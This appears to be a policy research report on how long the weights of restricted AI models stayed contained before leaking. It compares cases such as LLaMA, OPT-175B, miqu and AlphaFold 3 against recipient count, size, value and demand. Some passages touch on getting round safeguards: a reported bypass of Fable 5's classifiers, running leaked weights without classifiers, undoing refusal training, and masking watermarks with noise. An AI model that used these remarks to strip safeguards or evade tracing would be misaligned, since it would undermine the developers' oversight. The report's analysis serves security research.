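According to VentureBeat, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face on or about 28 January 2024, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. People guessed that the name stood for "Mistral quantized". Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on 31 January (the date is from Slashdot) that the model was the company's, and wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it.

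Miqu is more informative about recipients than the faster leaks, where nobody has established who leaked the weights, because Mistral blamed someone at an approved organisation. Mensch spoke of "a few selected customers", but Mistral has not said how many there were or how many of their employees could copy the files.

The containment time has an upper limit but no useful lower one. Mensch explained that Mistral had made the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2, and that this training finished on 27 September 2023, the day the company released Mistral 7B, its first open model. The leak came 123 days later. Customers must have received the finished model after 27 September, perhaps after further work to make it follow instructions. If the customer whose employee leaked it was among the first to get it, in October, the model stayed contained for about three months. If Mistral delivered the first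 copies in January, it stayed contained for a few weeks, and the case belongs with the fast leaks. Mensch called it an old model, which slightly favours an earlier delivery, but in early 2024 a four-month-old model could already seem old. A table of cases should therefore give the containment time as "at most 123 days".

The leaked files were small for such a capable model. In *miqu-1-70b*, miqudev offered three versions, of 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 GB, while 70 billion weights at 16 bits each would take up 140 GB. It is unclear from Mensch's wording whether Mistral delivered the model in compressed form or the employee compressed it. If Mistral delivered only compressed weights, the full-precision original may never have left the company. The public would have lost little as a result. Maxime Labonne, a machine learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase quoted by VentureBeat, soon recommended an uncompressed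 version by another user. Its maker probably worked from the leaked files, in which case that version restored the original format but not the lost precision.

Quick tests by enthusiasts drew interest to miqu. According to The Decoder, it matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model at the time, in most tests, and came second only to GPT-4 in one benchmark. About ten months later, miqu's page had 980 likes, compared with six for the copy of OPT-175B.

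Mensch also said that the leaked version carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies a copy. The watermark may be how he knew within three days that the source was a customer's employee, although he did not say that it was. In the Hacker News discussion of OPT-175B, one person had proposed a very simple watermark that adds 0.01 to a single weight, chosen at random for each recipient. Another replied that a leaker could hide such a mark by adding a little noise to the weights. Mistral's mark was evidently sturdier, or the leaker did not try to remove it. A watermark can deter only people who know about it and expect a penalty, and Mistral's did not prevent the leak. Neither did the identifier that was reportedly in the LLaMA files.

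Mistral made no visible attempt to get the weights back. Mensch proposed an edit to the Hugging Face page suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution". The company had newer models by then and told people to "stay tuned", so it had less to lose than a developer whose best model leaks. Customers of other companies therefore can't assume a developer will react the same way.

### GPT-2, overtaken by a replication

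OpenAI's GPT-2 shows how restricting access to a model can become pointless even without a leak. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model but published only the smallest of its four versions, because it was worried about misuse such as automated disinformation. In May it began sharing the largest version, which has 1.5 billion weights, with selected partners who were studying such risks. In August it named four research partners: Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. This was a very small group compared with the one given access to OPT-175B, though the list does not include how many people at each institution could open the files.

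On 22 August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, published their own model of the same size as OpenAI's GPT-2. They had followed OpenAI's description of its method, collected similar training text from the web and used about $50,000 of computing. Their model performed about as well as GPT-2 on several standard tests. OpenAI released the original on 5 November.

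Commey's figure of 264 days for GPT-2 runs from announcement to publication. For most of the first three months, OpenAI had not said that any partner held the largest version. The period of announced partner-only access lasted about six months, from May to November, and the replication was released less than four months into it. For the final 75 days, anyone could download a language model of that size and quality.

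The replication removed most of the protection that withholding the weights gave against misuse, since a person who wanted to mass-produce false news stories didn't need OpenAI's weights. But the partners could still finish their studies of how people respond to generated text and how to detect it. The six months can count toward an estimate of leak rates only after someone checks for unauthorised copies from that time. The model had 1.5 billion weights, so its files were small enough to fit on a memory stick.

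### AlphaFold 3 and the cases still to be checked

AlphaFold 3 predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and of the molecules that bind to them, including DNA and potential drugs. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs announced it in May 2024 and offered only hosted access. On 11 November 2024, Google DeepMind published the code and began offering the weights to academic researchers for non-commercial use. Applicants fill in a form, and the company decides at its discretion. Recipients may not share the weights, and the restrictions have no end date.

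Substitutes for AlphaFold 3 were available almost from the beginning. The start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1, a model for the same kind of prediction, in September 2024, two months before academics could first apply for AlphaFold 3. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1 later in November, under a licence that also permits commercial use. Both teams reported accuracy close to AlphaFold 3's. Researchers might still prefer AlphaFold 3 for particular kinds of molecule, but a biologist whom Google DeepMind turned down could use one of the substitutes instead.

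It is not yet known whether the AlphaFold 3 weights have leaked, and the answer matters a great deal for any estimate of containment time. If a careful search in December 2026 found no public copy, the case would add a minimum containment time of about 750 days, far longer than any other case described so far. If the search found a copy, the date of the leak would still need to be established. The outcomes are also unknown for the gated models in biology and medicine that followed in 2025 and 2026.

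A search for a leaked biological model should cover altered and renamed copies as well as the original files, and should include torrent indexes and specialist forums along with Hugging Face. Under Alpa's instructions, recipients of OPT-175B verify a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, for each of the model's 992 pieces. An investigator could look for the same codes in public repositories. But checksums would have missed both of the leaked copies described above, because conversion had changed the OPT-175B files and compression had changed Mistral's. Mistral's model was also posted under a new name, miqu.

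## Restricted releases that share access but not weights

In the cases so far, outsiders held copies of the weights, or probably did. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic instead let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, a language model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, without giving them a copy to download. Unauthorised users gained access on the day of the announcement. Some press coverage called this a leak, but it did not make the weights public.

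### Who could use Mythos between April and July 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April as part of Project Glasswing, a programme meant to let defenders find and fix flaws in important software before attackers have similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Participants could use the model through Anthropic's own service or the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Many partners had been using it for several weeks before the announcement, so access probably began in March.

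A small group in a private online forum began using the model without permission on 7 April, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which came out two weeks later. Bloomberg relied on documents and one anonymous person. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account, and that the group reportedly did not use the model for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments".

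On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A week later, a Reuters article published in the South China Morning Post as *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) put the total at about 200. The number with working access was probably lower, because each new organisation first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Outlook Business reports that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost its invitation before it got access.

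Anthropic released two versions of a newer model on 9 June. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while a small number of Glasswing partners got access to Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 has stricter classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers the blocked requests.

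Three days later the US government placed export controls on both versions, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both versions for everyone. It said its other models were unaffected, and at least some early partners kept access to Mythos Preview. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, names two, the network equipment maker Cisco and the industrial-cybersecurity company Dragos. An account that says only that "Mythos" went offline in June 2026 mixes up two models.

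| From | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 April | About 50 organisations | Not yet released | Not yet released |
| 2 June | About 200 organisations, including new invitees | Not yet released | Not yet released |
| 9 June | As before | A small number of Glasswing partners | The public |
| 12 June | At least some early partners | Shut off | Shut off |
| 26 June | At least some early partners | A set of US organisations | Shut off |
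| 1 July | No change announced | Restored, with access for more partners still under discussion the day before | The public |

Mythos 5 is thus a second restricted hosted release with well-documented dates. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, mentions that OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, but using this as a third case would require firm dates for when that restriction began and ended.

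### Unauthorised use, disclosed information and public weights

In March, before Mythos launched, a data leak revealed that Anthropic had a powerful new model, as Nolan (2026) recalls in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. This information might have helped competitors or embarrassed the company, but it did not let anyone run the model.

The group in the April incident had only unauthorised access to the hosted model, although Fortune (2026) described the model as having "leaked so quickly". Its members could do roughly what an approved user could do while their access lasted, but they had no weight files to post.

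For measuring containment time, a leak counts only if it makes the weights themselves public, as the LLaMA torrent did. Counting the April incident as a leak would give Mythos Preview a containment time of zero days, shorter than in any case where the time is known, and counting the March disclosure would give it a negative time.

The Glasswing partners could use Mythos Preview but had no weights to leak. The case is therefore evidence about how well a developer and its hosting companies protect files on their own machines. Adding it to the record of gated downloads as a gate that held for at least 242 days, from 7 April to 5 December 2026, would make sharing copies look safer than it is.

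Customers could use Mythos Preview through three outside companies' cloud platforms, so the weights were probably on servers in those companies' data centres too. Anthropic's announcement does not state whether any of the companies' staff could open the files. Even if staff at all three could, that would be far fewer organisations than the 668 that Meta had approved for OPT-175B by July 2022.

Some reports don't make clear whether a group used a restricted model or copied its weights. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) repeats a claim by the news site Semafor, based on one unnamed source, that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group of having "accessed" Mythos 5. Anthropic gave a different reason for the export limits, a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. If the suspicion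 was correct, "accessed" could mean that the group only used the model through somebody's account, or that it copied the weights, which would be much more serious.

Offers from resellers are even weaker evidence. Tom's Hardware describes a grey market in China that sells cut-price access to Claude models through intermediary servers. These resellers forward customers' requests to the hosted model and never hold the weights. Researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security audited 17 such services and found that many answers came from models other than the one advertised. One product sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with almost 84% for Google's official service. An advertisement for Mythos access therefore does not show that the seller has access, let alone that the weights are in circulation.

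Neither Anthropic's accounts of the April-to-July events nor the press coverage by Fortune and Reuters mentions a public copy of the weights. This is weaker evidence than a dedicated search, so a case record should read "no public copy reported" until someone has done one. The lack of reports is still some evidence that no copy became public. Hardly anyone noticed the public copy of OPT-175B, but a working copy of Mythos Preview would probably have made headlines within days.

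A fake leak of Mythos 5 could also make headlines, and it would be harder to expose than in earlier cases. The size of the leaked Llama 3.1 405B file matched the number of weights Meta had announced. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic has not disclosed Mythos 5's structure or number of weights, so outsiders could not make the same check. They would have to run the files and compare the answers with the hosted model's.

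### Why a developer can withdraw hosted access

Since a hosted model runs only on the operator's servers, the operator can quickly withdraw access by refusing requests from one account or from all of them. The order of 12 June reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and the company said it had roughly 90 minutes to comply. If Anthropic had sent the weights to 200 organisations, it would have had to ask each one to delete its files and trust that it had done so.

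The operator can also repair a hosted model for everyone at once. By 30 June Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, and Fable 5 users could not keep the old one. People with their own copy of the weights could run the model without the classifiers, which are separate systems. A leak of Fable 5's weights would therefore give the public something close to Mythos 5, although users would also have to undo the model's training to decline some dangerous requests.

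The public launch of Fable 5 did not end the containment of its weights, because people could use the model without having a copy of them. Anthropic spoke of a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

An operator can withdraw access only once it knows whom to cut off. The unauthorised group had used Mythos Preview for two weeks when Bloomberg published its report, and Fortune wrote that the group still had access. Anthropic's statement that it was investigating "a report" suggests but does not prove that the company had not detected the group itself. Withdrawing access also cannot take back answers the model has already given. If an attacker had used those two weeks to find a flaw in a widely used program, they would still know about the flaw after losing access. The danger of a model like this one lies largely in what it can find, so a short period of unauthorised use could do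 real damage even though the weights stay contained.

People with access to a model can also use its answers to help build a substitute. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers and runs the result on its own servers, where the original company cannot switch it off. Anthropic had observed no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5 when it published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) in September. Hosting also does not stop competitors from training equally capable models independently. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months.

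A developer that can cut off an intruder's access can also cut off legitimate users. Most customers who lost Fable 5 on 12 June had done nothing wrong, and they waited 19 days to get it back. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries. An organisation with the weights on its own machines could have kept using the model, whether or not the law allowed it.

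### What researchers lose without the weights

Hosted access suited the Glasswing partners because they needed only the model's answers to search their own software for flaws. By early June they had found more than 10,000 flaws that Anthropic classed as high or critical severity.

Someone who studies how a model arrives at its answers needs more than the finished text that an ordinary hosted service returns. One common method is to record the numbers that the model computes internally while it processes a sentence, change some of them and see how the answer changes. Testing how easily an attacker could train away a model's refusals, as Lermen and colleagues did with Llama 2-Chat, also requires altering the weights. A developer could offer retraining as a hosted service, but it would decide which experiments to allow and might well forbid that one.

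Hosted models also make it harder to repeat an experiment. A downloaded file stays the same, whereas Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a classifier that blocks more harmless programming requests than before. A researcher who ran the same test in early June and again in July could get different results from the same underlying model. Some answers in a test of Fable 5 would also come from Opus 4.8, the fallback model. Anthropic notifies users when this happens, so researchers can separate those answers. The company told Nolan that at least 95% of sessions involve no switch to the fallback.

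Privacy may rule out hosted access for some projects, because users have to send their data to someone else's servers. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so it can investigate misuse. A hospital that wanted to test a model on patient records might be unable to accept this, but if it had the weights, it could analyse the records on its own computers.

Hosted research also costs more with every request. Anthropic planned to charge Mythos Preview participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens after they had used up their free credits. A token is a short piece of text, such as part of a word. At those prices, an experiment with 100,000 questions of 1,000 tokens each and answers of 500 tokens would cost $8,750 each time it was run. Researchers who download the weights pay no such fee, but they have to pay for hardware that can run the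 model, which could easily cost more if the model is very large.

Some researchers can use an openly released model instead, as people without access to OPT-175B could use the version with 66 billion weights. An open model is enough for many questions about how language models work in general. It is much less useful for learning why Mythos Preview is so good at finding flaws, since a weaker model may lack whatever produces that ability.

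## Whether recipients, size, value and demand explain the timing

Eight restricted models are documented well enough to compare. Outsiders held, or very probably held, copies of the weights in all eight cases. Some of the models stayed contained for about a week, while OPT-175B probably stayed contained for seven months or more. The number of recipients, model size, commercial value and public demand are all possible explanations, but none correctly ranks all eight models by how long they stayed contained. Demand comes closest, although most measures of it date from after the leak.

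### The eight cases side by side

AlphaFold 3's weights were public by 4 September 2026, when a compressed copy that anyone could download was on Hugging Face. sokrypton's *LocalFold browser weights* describes it as the version that localfold.org loads into a visitor's browser, and warns that downloading the files means accepting Google DeepMind's terms. But Google DeepMind's request form, *AlphaFold 3*, says people may use the weights only if they received them directly from Google. sokrypton doesn't mention any permission to publish them, and unless Google DeepMind gave it, this was a leak.

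In either case, containment ended at most 662 days after applications opened on 11 November 2024. The actual time could be much shorter, because an earlier copy may have gone unnoticed, as the copy of OPT-175B did.

| Model | Containment time | Recipients | File size | Needed to run it | Commercial value | Sign of demand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion | At most 7 days; 12 if the leak report is wrong | About 1,000 planned | 4.27 GB | Consumer graphics card, under 10 GB | Free release planned | Over 10,000 beta testers |
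| LLaMA | At most 6 or 7 days | Unknown | About 236 GB for all four sizes | Smallest size: close to 30 GB at first, a consumer card within days | Non-commercial licence | Over 100,000 requests by July 2023, including those after the leak |
| SDXL 0.9 | About 14 days | Unknown | 91.3 GB (torrent) | Consumer graphics card, 8 GB | Hosted version for customers; free release planned | Nearly 7,000 beta users |
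| miqu | At most 123 days | "A few" customers; number unknown | 25.5 to 48.8 GB | At least 25.5 GB of memory, judging by file size | Supplied to business customers | 980 likes, all after the leak |
| GPT-2 (largest version) | About 6 months without a known leak | Four named institutions | About 3 GB at 16 bits per weight | At least 3 GB of memory, judging by file size | Unknown | Outsiders spent about $50,000 to rebuild it |
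| OPT-175B | 7 to 14 months; at most 5 if the October 2022 copy was real | 668 approved by day 84 | About 350 GB at 16 bits per weight | At least 350 GB of GPU memory | Non-commercial licence | Over 4,500 requests by day 84 |
| AlphaFold 3 | At most 662 days | Unknown | 265 MB compressed; original unknown | Compressed copy runs in a browser | Sister company uses it to develop drugs | Number of requests unknown |
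| Llama 3.1 405B | Unknown | Unknown; probably launch partners | About 820 GB | About 253 GB at 5 bits per weight | Free release planned | Unknown before the leak |

The recipients column is the weakest, with no figure at all for five of the eight models.

### Recipients

The number of recipients probably did not decide the timing. OPT-175B had 668 approved entities, yet it probably stayed contained longer than miqu, which had only a few customers. Stable Diffusion leaked within a week or two, although its planned number of recipients was not much higher than OPT-175B's.

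This weakens the recipient explanation less than it seems to, because "a few customers" is a count of organisations, not of people with access. One customer could have put the files in a folder that fifty engineers could open. Counting approvals for AlphaFold 3 may likewise understate how many people have access. According to Boston University's instructions for staff and students, the second page of the application form has a single question, about whether the applicant intends to give other researchers access to the weights. Google DeepMind's terms allow sharing within an organisation, so one approval may cover a whole department.

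Recipients also differ in how carefully they treat the files. In a post that VentureBeat quotes, Mistral's chief executive, Mensch, wrote that the company had distributed the leaked model "quite openly", so customers may not have thought it very secret. Meta gave priority for OPT-175B to applicants with publications and institutional addresses, who had reputations to lose and were easy to find.

There is now better evidence that LLaMA leaked through a recipient. Shawn Presser, who posts as shawwn, started downloading the 4chan torrent and found a working download link among the files. He concluded that Meta had sent the link to an approved applicant, who had accidentally included it in the torrent. The link delivered the weights directly from Meta's servers at 220 megabytes a second until Meta disabled it, within two hours of Presser publicizing it. His copy could therefore come from Meta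 and still trace back to the 4chan leak. Somebody could have borrowed or stolen the link, so the applicant may not have been the leaker. Still, LLaMA and miqu are the two cases in which the leak can be traced with some confidence to access that the developer had granted.

On this evidence, a model given to a handful of recipients can leak, and one given to hundreds can stay contained for more than a few weeks. Extra recipients still add risk. For the same model and equally careful people, each additional copy gives somebody else a chance to leak it, and GPT-2, which went to four institutions, has no known leak.

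### Size

Copying a model is easy at every size in the table. The leaked files of Llama 3.1 405B were about 190 times as large as Stable Diffusion's, and they still spread. The number of people sharing a torrent and the speed of their connections can matter as much as the size of the files. Presser expected the LLaMA torrent to take more than 16 hours. At the speed Wallstreetcn reported, the Llama 3.1 405B download would have taken about as long, although its files were more than three times as large. Wallstreetcn took that speed as a sign that many people were downloading the torrent.

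Presser explained that most storage providers charge for each gigabyte people download, so hosting a popular model could cost thousands of dollars. He avoided this by using a Cloudflare service with no such charge, and had a complete mirror of LLaMA online 90 minutes after he started. Sharing the file by torrent also avoids the charge. A leak needs only one person willing to do the first upload, so even a tedious upload is unlikely to prevent one.

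The cost of running a model is a more likely explanation. Stable Diffusion and SDXL 0.9 both ran on graphics cards that many hobbyists already owned, whereas Meta AI said OPT-175B could run on as few as 16 data-centre GPUs. Fewer people would bother with a leaked copy of a model that is expensive to run, which probably helps explain why OPT-175B attracted so little attention.

The hardware needed to run a model can also shrink quickly once many people have the weights. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* reports that the smallest LLaMA model at first needed close to 30 GB of GPU memory. Within days, users had compressed it enough to run on an RTX 3060, a consumer card. A model's hardware requirements on release day can therefore understate how attractive it will soon be to leakers.

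But the computing power needed to run a model doesn't explain the timing either. Llama 3.1 405B leaked despite being the most demanding model in the table. GPT-2 was small enough to run on ordinary computers and is not known to have leaked. The AlphaFold 3 copy is smaller still. At 5 bits per weight, its 265 MB can hold at most about 424 million weights, less than half of the roughly 890 million that Civitai gives for Stable Diffusion 1.4. If size determined the timing, AlphaFold 3 should have been among the first to leak.

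### Commercial value

Outsiders have more reason to want a commercially valuable model, but its developer and recipients also have more reason to guard it. So it is not obvious whether commercial value should lengthen or shorten the containment time.

Miqu was the only one of the eight models whose developer is known to have supplied the weights to business customers for commercial use. Its containment time was either between those of Meta's two research models, whose licences ruled out commercial use, or close to the shorter of the two. Miqu had also become less valuable by the time it leaked, because Mistral was already giving away Mixtral, which many people considered the best open language model.

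AlphaFold 3 is a better test of high commercial value. The Decoder quotes Pushmeet Kohli, Google DeepMind's head of AI science, on the need to balance scientific access with Isomorphic Labs' ability to pursue commercial drug discovery. The hosted version at first allowed ten predictions a day and could not predict how proteins bind to potential drugs. These limits gave researchers a good reason to want the weights, yet the first known public copy appeared almost two years after academics could first apply for them.

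Commercial value may matter less than expected because posting weights publicly earns the leaker nothing. The person who put LLaMA on 4chan posted it in a thread where people tested chatbots for role-playing, and Mensch described the miqu leaker as "over-enthusiastic". Neither seems to have been after money. Someone seeking money would do better to sell the files privately or use them secretly. A drug company that built a product on leaked AlphaFold 3 weights would also risk a lawsuit from Google. Commercial value could therefore be a strong predictor of secret theft but a poor predictor of public leaks, which are all that containment time measures.

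### Demand

Access requests seem to be the most direct measure of demand. Meta received more than 4,500 requests for OPT-175B in 84 days, or about 54 a day. Meta (2023) reported more than 100,000 requests for the first LLaMA when it announced Llama 2 on 18 July 2023. That is about 690 a day over 144 days, 13 times the rate for OPT-175B.

However, most of those 144 days came after the leak, which had made LLaMA famous. Some applicants may have wanted permission to use a model they could already get by torrent. Request counts also rise when access is easy. Meta's *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (2023) reports more than 150,000 download requests in one week for a model that the company no longer restricted to researchers. A fair comparison would require the number of LLaMA requests before 2 March 2023, which Meta has not published.

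Community size doesn't explain the timing any better. Nearly 7,000 people used the beta version of SDXL, according to Stability AI, and they made just over 20,000 images a day. Demand, measured in images, was about 85 times lower than in Stable Diffusion's beta test, but SDXL 0.9 stayed contained for only one to two weeks longer. This is probably because many enthusiasts were by then running older versions of Stable Diffusion at home and didn't need a hosted beta, even though they had the most use for new weights. "Likes" on Hugging Face have a different flaw, since users can give them only after a copy is public.

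A third measure is a model's lead over the free alternatives. It needs no data from the developer, and it fits the cases better than request counts or community size. When Stable Diffusion leaked, its best-known rival, OpenAI's DALL-E 2, was available only as a hosted service. CyberScoop described LLaMA as the most powerful language model available to the public. Miqu came close to GPT-4 on one test, which no open model was known to have done. At its release, Llama 3.1 405B ranked second among the 67 models, including closed ones, that Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* covers. It scored 128 on Epoch's capability index, against 121 for the open model that Meta had released in April 2024.

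OPT-175B had less of a lead over public models, because people could already download EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion weights, and Meta's own smaller OPT models. *GPT-Free* mentions that BigScience, a project led by Hugging Face, aimed to release a model with 200 billion weights.

AlphaFold 3 faced even stronger competition. *AlphaFold3-family model weights, converted to run in one package* offers seven openly licensed models of the same design. Their maintainer tested them on one small protein, measuring how far the predicted atoms were from their true positions. Boltz-2 was off by 0.52 ångströms and Protenix-v2 by 0.67, compared with 0.61 for AlphaFold 3. The other five were off by 0.99 to 1.75. A test on one protein proves little about general accuracy, but it suggests that many biologists could manage without AlphaFold 3. Companies had an extra reason to use a substitute. Science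 News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* explains that they may develop drugs with OpenFold3 but not with AlphaFold 3, whose licence forbids it.

Two difficulties remain. First, partners had GPT-2's largest version for more than three months while it had no free equivalent, and no leak is known from that period. The small number of partners may have offset the high demand. Second, somebody posted AlphaFold 3 even though free substitutes existed. The package of seven substitutes runs on sokrypton's code, so the person who posted AlphaFold 3 knew the alternatives very well. Hindsight is also a problem, because it is easy to call a model far ahead of its rivals after learning that people leaked it.

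### OPT-175B and LLaMA

The closest comparison in the record is between two Meta language models, OPT-175B and LLaMA. Meta offered both to the same kinds of applicants, for non-commercial use only and with no date for a public release. Yet OPT-175B probably stayed contained at least 30 times as long as LLaMA.

| What differed | OPT-175B | LLaMA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller versions | Openly released, up to 66 billion weights | Restricted along with the largest |
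| Quality | Roughly equal to GPT-3 | Better than GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in Meta's tests |
| Memory needed for GPT-3's level | About 350 GB | About 26 GB (13-billion version at 16 bits) |
| Launch of ChatGPT | About seven months after the announcement | About three months before the announcement |
| Approvals | 668 in 84 days | Unknown |

Access to the smaller models may be the most important difference between OPT and LLaMA. Meta released every OPT model that an ordinary laboratory could run and restricted only OPT-175B, which hardly anyone could run. A leak would therefore have given most people nothing they could use. With LLaMA, Meta restricted the useful smaller models too. The 13-billion-parameter version needed less than a tenth of the memory of OPT-175B, and it beat GPT-3 on numerous benchmarks, according to Meta's tests as reported by The Verge.

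In a March 2023 interview, Presser mistakenly said that the largest public language model so far had 20 billion weights. Meta had openly released a 30-billion-weight OPT model ten months earlier. If someone so involved in sharing models had forgotten it or did not think it worth counting, demand for the 175-billion-weight version was probably low.

ChatGPT introduced a huge audience to language models between the releases of OPT-175B and LLaMA. CoinGeek reported in 2023 that it had gained more than 100 million users since its launch in November 2022. This must have increased interest in LLaMA, but it can't be the whole explanation, because OPT-175B was still restricted after ChatGPT came out. In the last week of February 2023, recipients probably held both models, and the public excitement about chatbots applied equally to both. They had held OPT-175B for months, but the model that leaked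 was LLaMA, which they had just received. Unless a copy of OPT-175B was already public by then, something about LLaMA itself must have mattered, such as its quality, its smaller versions or its novelty.

The pace of approvals is the hardest difference to assess. Meta approved an average of eight entities a day for OPT-175B. At that pace, LLaMA would have had about 56 recipients after a week, far fewer than the 668 that Meta had already approved for OPT-175B in July 2022, and the number of recipients would be a poor explanation for the faster leak. But if Meta sped up its checks and approved several thousand applicants in the first week, the number of recipients might explain most of the difference. The public record does not show which of these happened.

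Luck is another possible explanation, since one careless or determined person is enough for a leak. Suppose both models had the same constant risk of leaking each day. The chance that one would stay contained at least r times as long as the other is then 2/(1 + r). With 7 days for LLaMA and 210 to 417 days for OPT-175B, r is between 30 and about 60, and the chance is between 3% and 6%. If the copy of October 2022 was real, OPT-175B lasted at most 153 days, and the chance rises to at least 9%. The two models attract comparison because their outcomes were so different, so these percentages make luck look less likely than it is.

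The comparison is good evidence that the gap wasn't caused by Meta's reputation, the non-commercial licence or the kind of applicant, since both releases shared these. Commercial value doesn't obviously explain the gap either. The comparison cannot separate the effects of quality and ease of use, because LLaMA improved on OPT-175B in both. It also cannot separate either effect from that of the number of approvals unless Meta discloses that number.

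### Too few cases for a regression

A regression estimates how much each factor contributes while holding the others constant. With four factors and a baseline, it would have to estimate five numbers from eight cases. Even if no information were missing from those cases, that would leave very little data for checking the result.

Only Stable Diffusion and OPT-175B have both a time to leak known to within a factor of about two and a figure for recipients, and Stable Diffusion's figure is the number planned. If we filled the gaps with guesses, the result would depend on the guesses. For example, the slope of a straight line fitted to time to leak against recipients, on logarithmic scales, depends on how many recipients LLaMA had. With Stable Diffusion at 1,000 recipients and 7 days, OPT-175B at 668 recipients and 300 days, and LLaMA at 7 days, the line slopes downwards if LLaMA had 5,000 recipients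 but upwards if it had 50, as if sharing a model more widely kept it contained for longer. Both numbers are compatible with what Meta has disclosed.

The factors also change together, so better guesses would not solve the problem. LLaMA was more capable than OPT-175B, easier to run and released at a time of greater public interest, so comparing these two cases cannot show how much each factor contributed. Developers also choose recipients with the risk in mind. OpenAI shared GPT-2 with very few partners because it was worried about misuse. If developers are strictest with the models that people most want to leak, a regression with a poor measure of demand will make small groups of recipients look more dangerous than they are.

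The cases are not independent either. Five of the eight involve Meta or Stability AI, and each company's habits affect several rows of the table. Most of the models are in the table because their leaks made news, so any regression would also be biased toward famous leaks.

### What developers could publish

Some developers already hold much of the missing data. Google DeepMind tells applicants for AlphaFold 3 that it may keep time-stamped records of their access and downloads, and that each file contains an identifier specific to their application. Answers to the question that Boston University describes would also give the company a rough count of approvals that cover more than one person. Google DeepMind could publish weekly counts of approvals and downloads without naming anyone.

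In a letter dated 6 June 2023 (U.S. Senate, 2023), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta for similar information by 15 June: how many researchers it had approved for LLaMA, how it had selected them and which safeguards it had used. Meta's Llama 2 announcement a month later gave the number of requests but not approvals. The senators did not ask when each approval took place, so a total from June would not have shown how many people had the weights on the day of the leak.

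To separate the four factors, researchers would need weekly counts of requests, approvals and downloads from many restricted releases, including ones that never leaked. They would also need to estimate how many people could open each copy. Precise results would require dozens of leaks. The statistical uncertainty in an average leak rate is about 50% after four leaks and about 20% after 25, and dividing the cases by size or demand would increase it.

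It would take much less data, perhaps only a few leaks, to learn whether leaks tend to come from people who have just received a model or from people who have had it for months. If a leaked copy still contains the recipient's identifier, the developer can look up when that recipient downloaded the weights and calculate how long they had them before the leak. Meta could probably calculate this interval for LLaMA today, because the torrent contained the download link.

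## Whether a leak becomes certain as recipients increase

Each additional recipient of a model's weights could leak them, so in principle a leak becomes nearly certain once enough people have a copy. How many recipients it takes for a leak to become likely depends on each recipient's chance of leaking, which nobody has measured well. The number can be far higher if recipients tend to leak for the same reasons.

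### What people have claimed

The published claims are weaker than the argument for certainty. Seger and colleagues write in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that leaks should be frequent because weights come in fairly small files, usually under 256 GB, that are easy to share without a trace. They give LLaMA as their example and do not mention the number of recipients. Leaks could also be frequent across the field even if most individual access restrictions hold. Parts of their reasoning now look weaker. Llama 3.1 405B leaked at about 820 GB, so a leak does not require small files, and Mistral's watermark suggests that sharing is not always untraceable.

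Solaiman calls gated downloads technically unreliable but still counts them as a barrier. Gipiškis and colleagues say that the risk of a leak can increase as more people gain access, and that it becomes harder to work out who was responsible. In a response to a US government inquiry, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), which studies catastrophic risks from AI, argues that weights are safest in a few well-protected places. Wider distribution adds people who have lawful access and could share the files, and gives thieves more places to attack. MIRI's example is a model installed on consumer devices, which would involve far more copies than any gated release described so far.

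In the same inquiry, Meta (2024) used the risk of leaks to argue for open release. It wrote that the weights of closed models "can always end up being in the public domain" and concluded that closed models are not inherently safer. The risk of a leak does not establish this by itself, because a closed model is out of most people's reach until it leaks, while anyone can download an open model at once. Meta's argument relies at least as much on the expectation that equally capable open models will exist anyway, which is a point about replication. Meta also restricts some of its own models. It gave only a small group of researchers access to Audiobox, an audio model, because of concerns such as voice impersonation.

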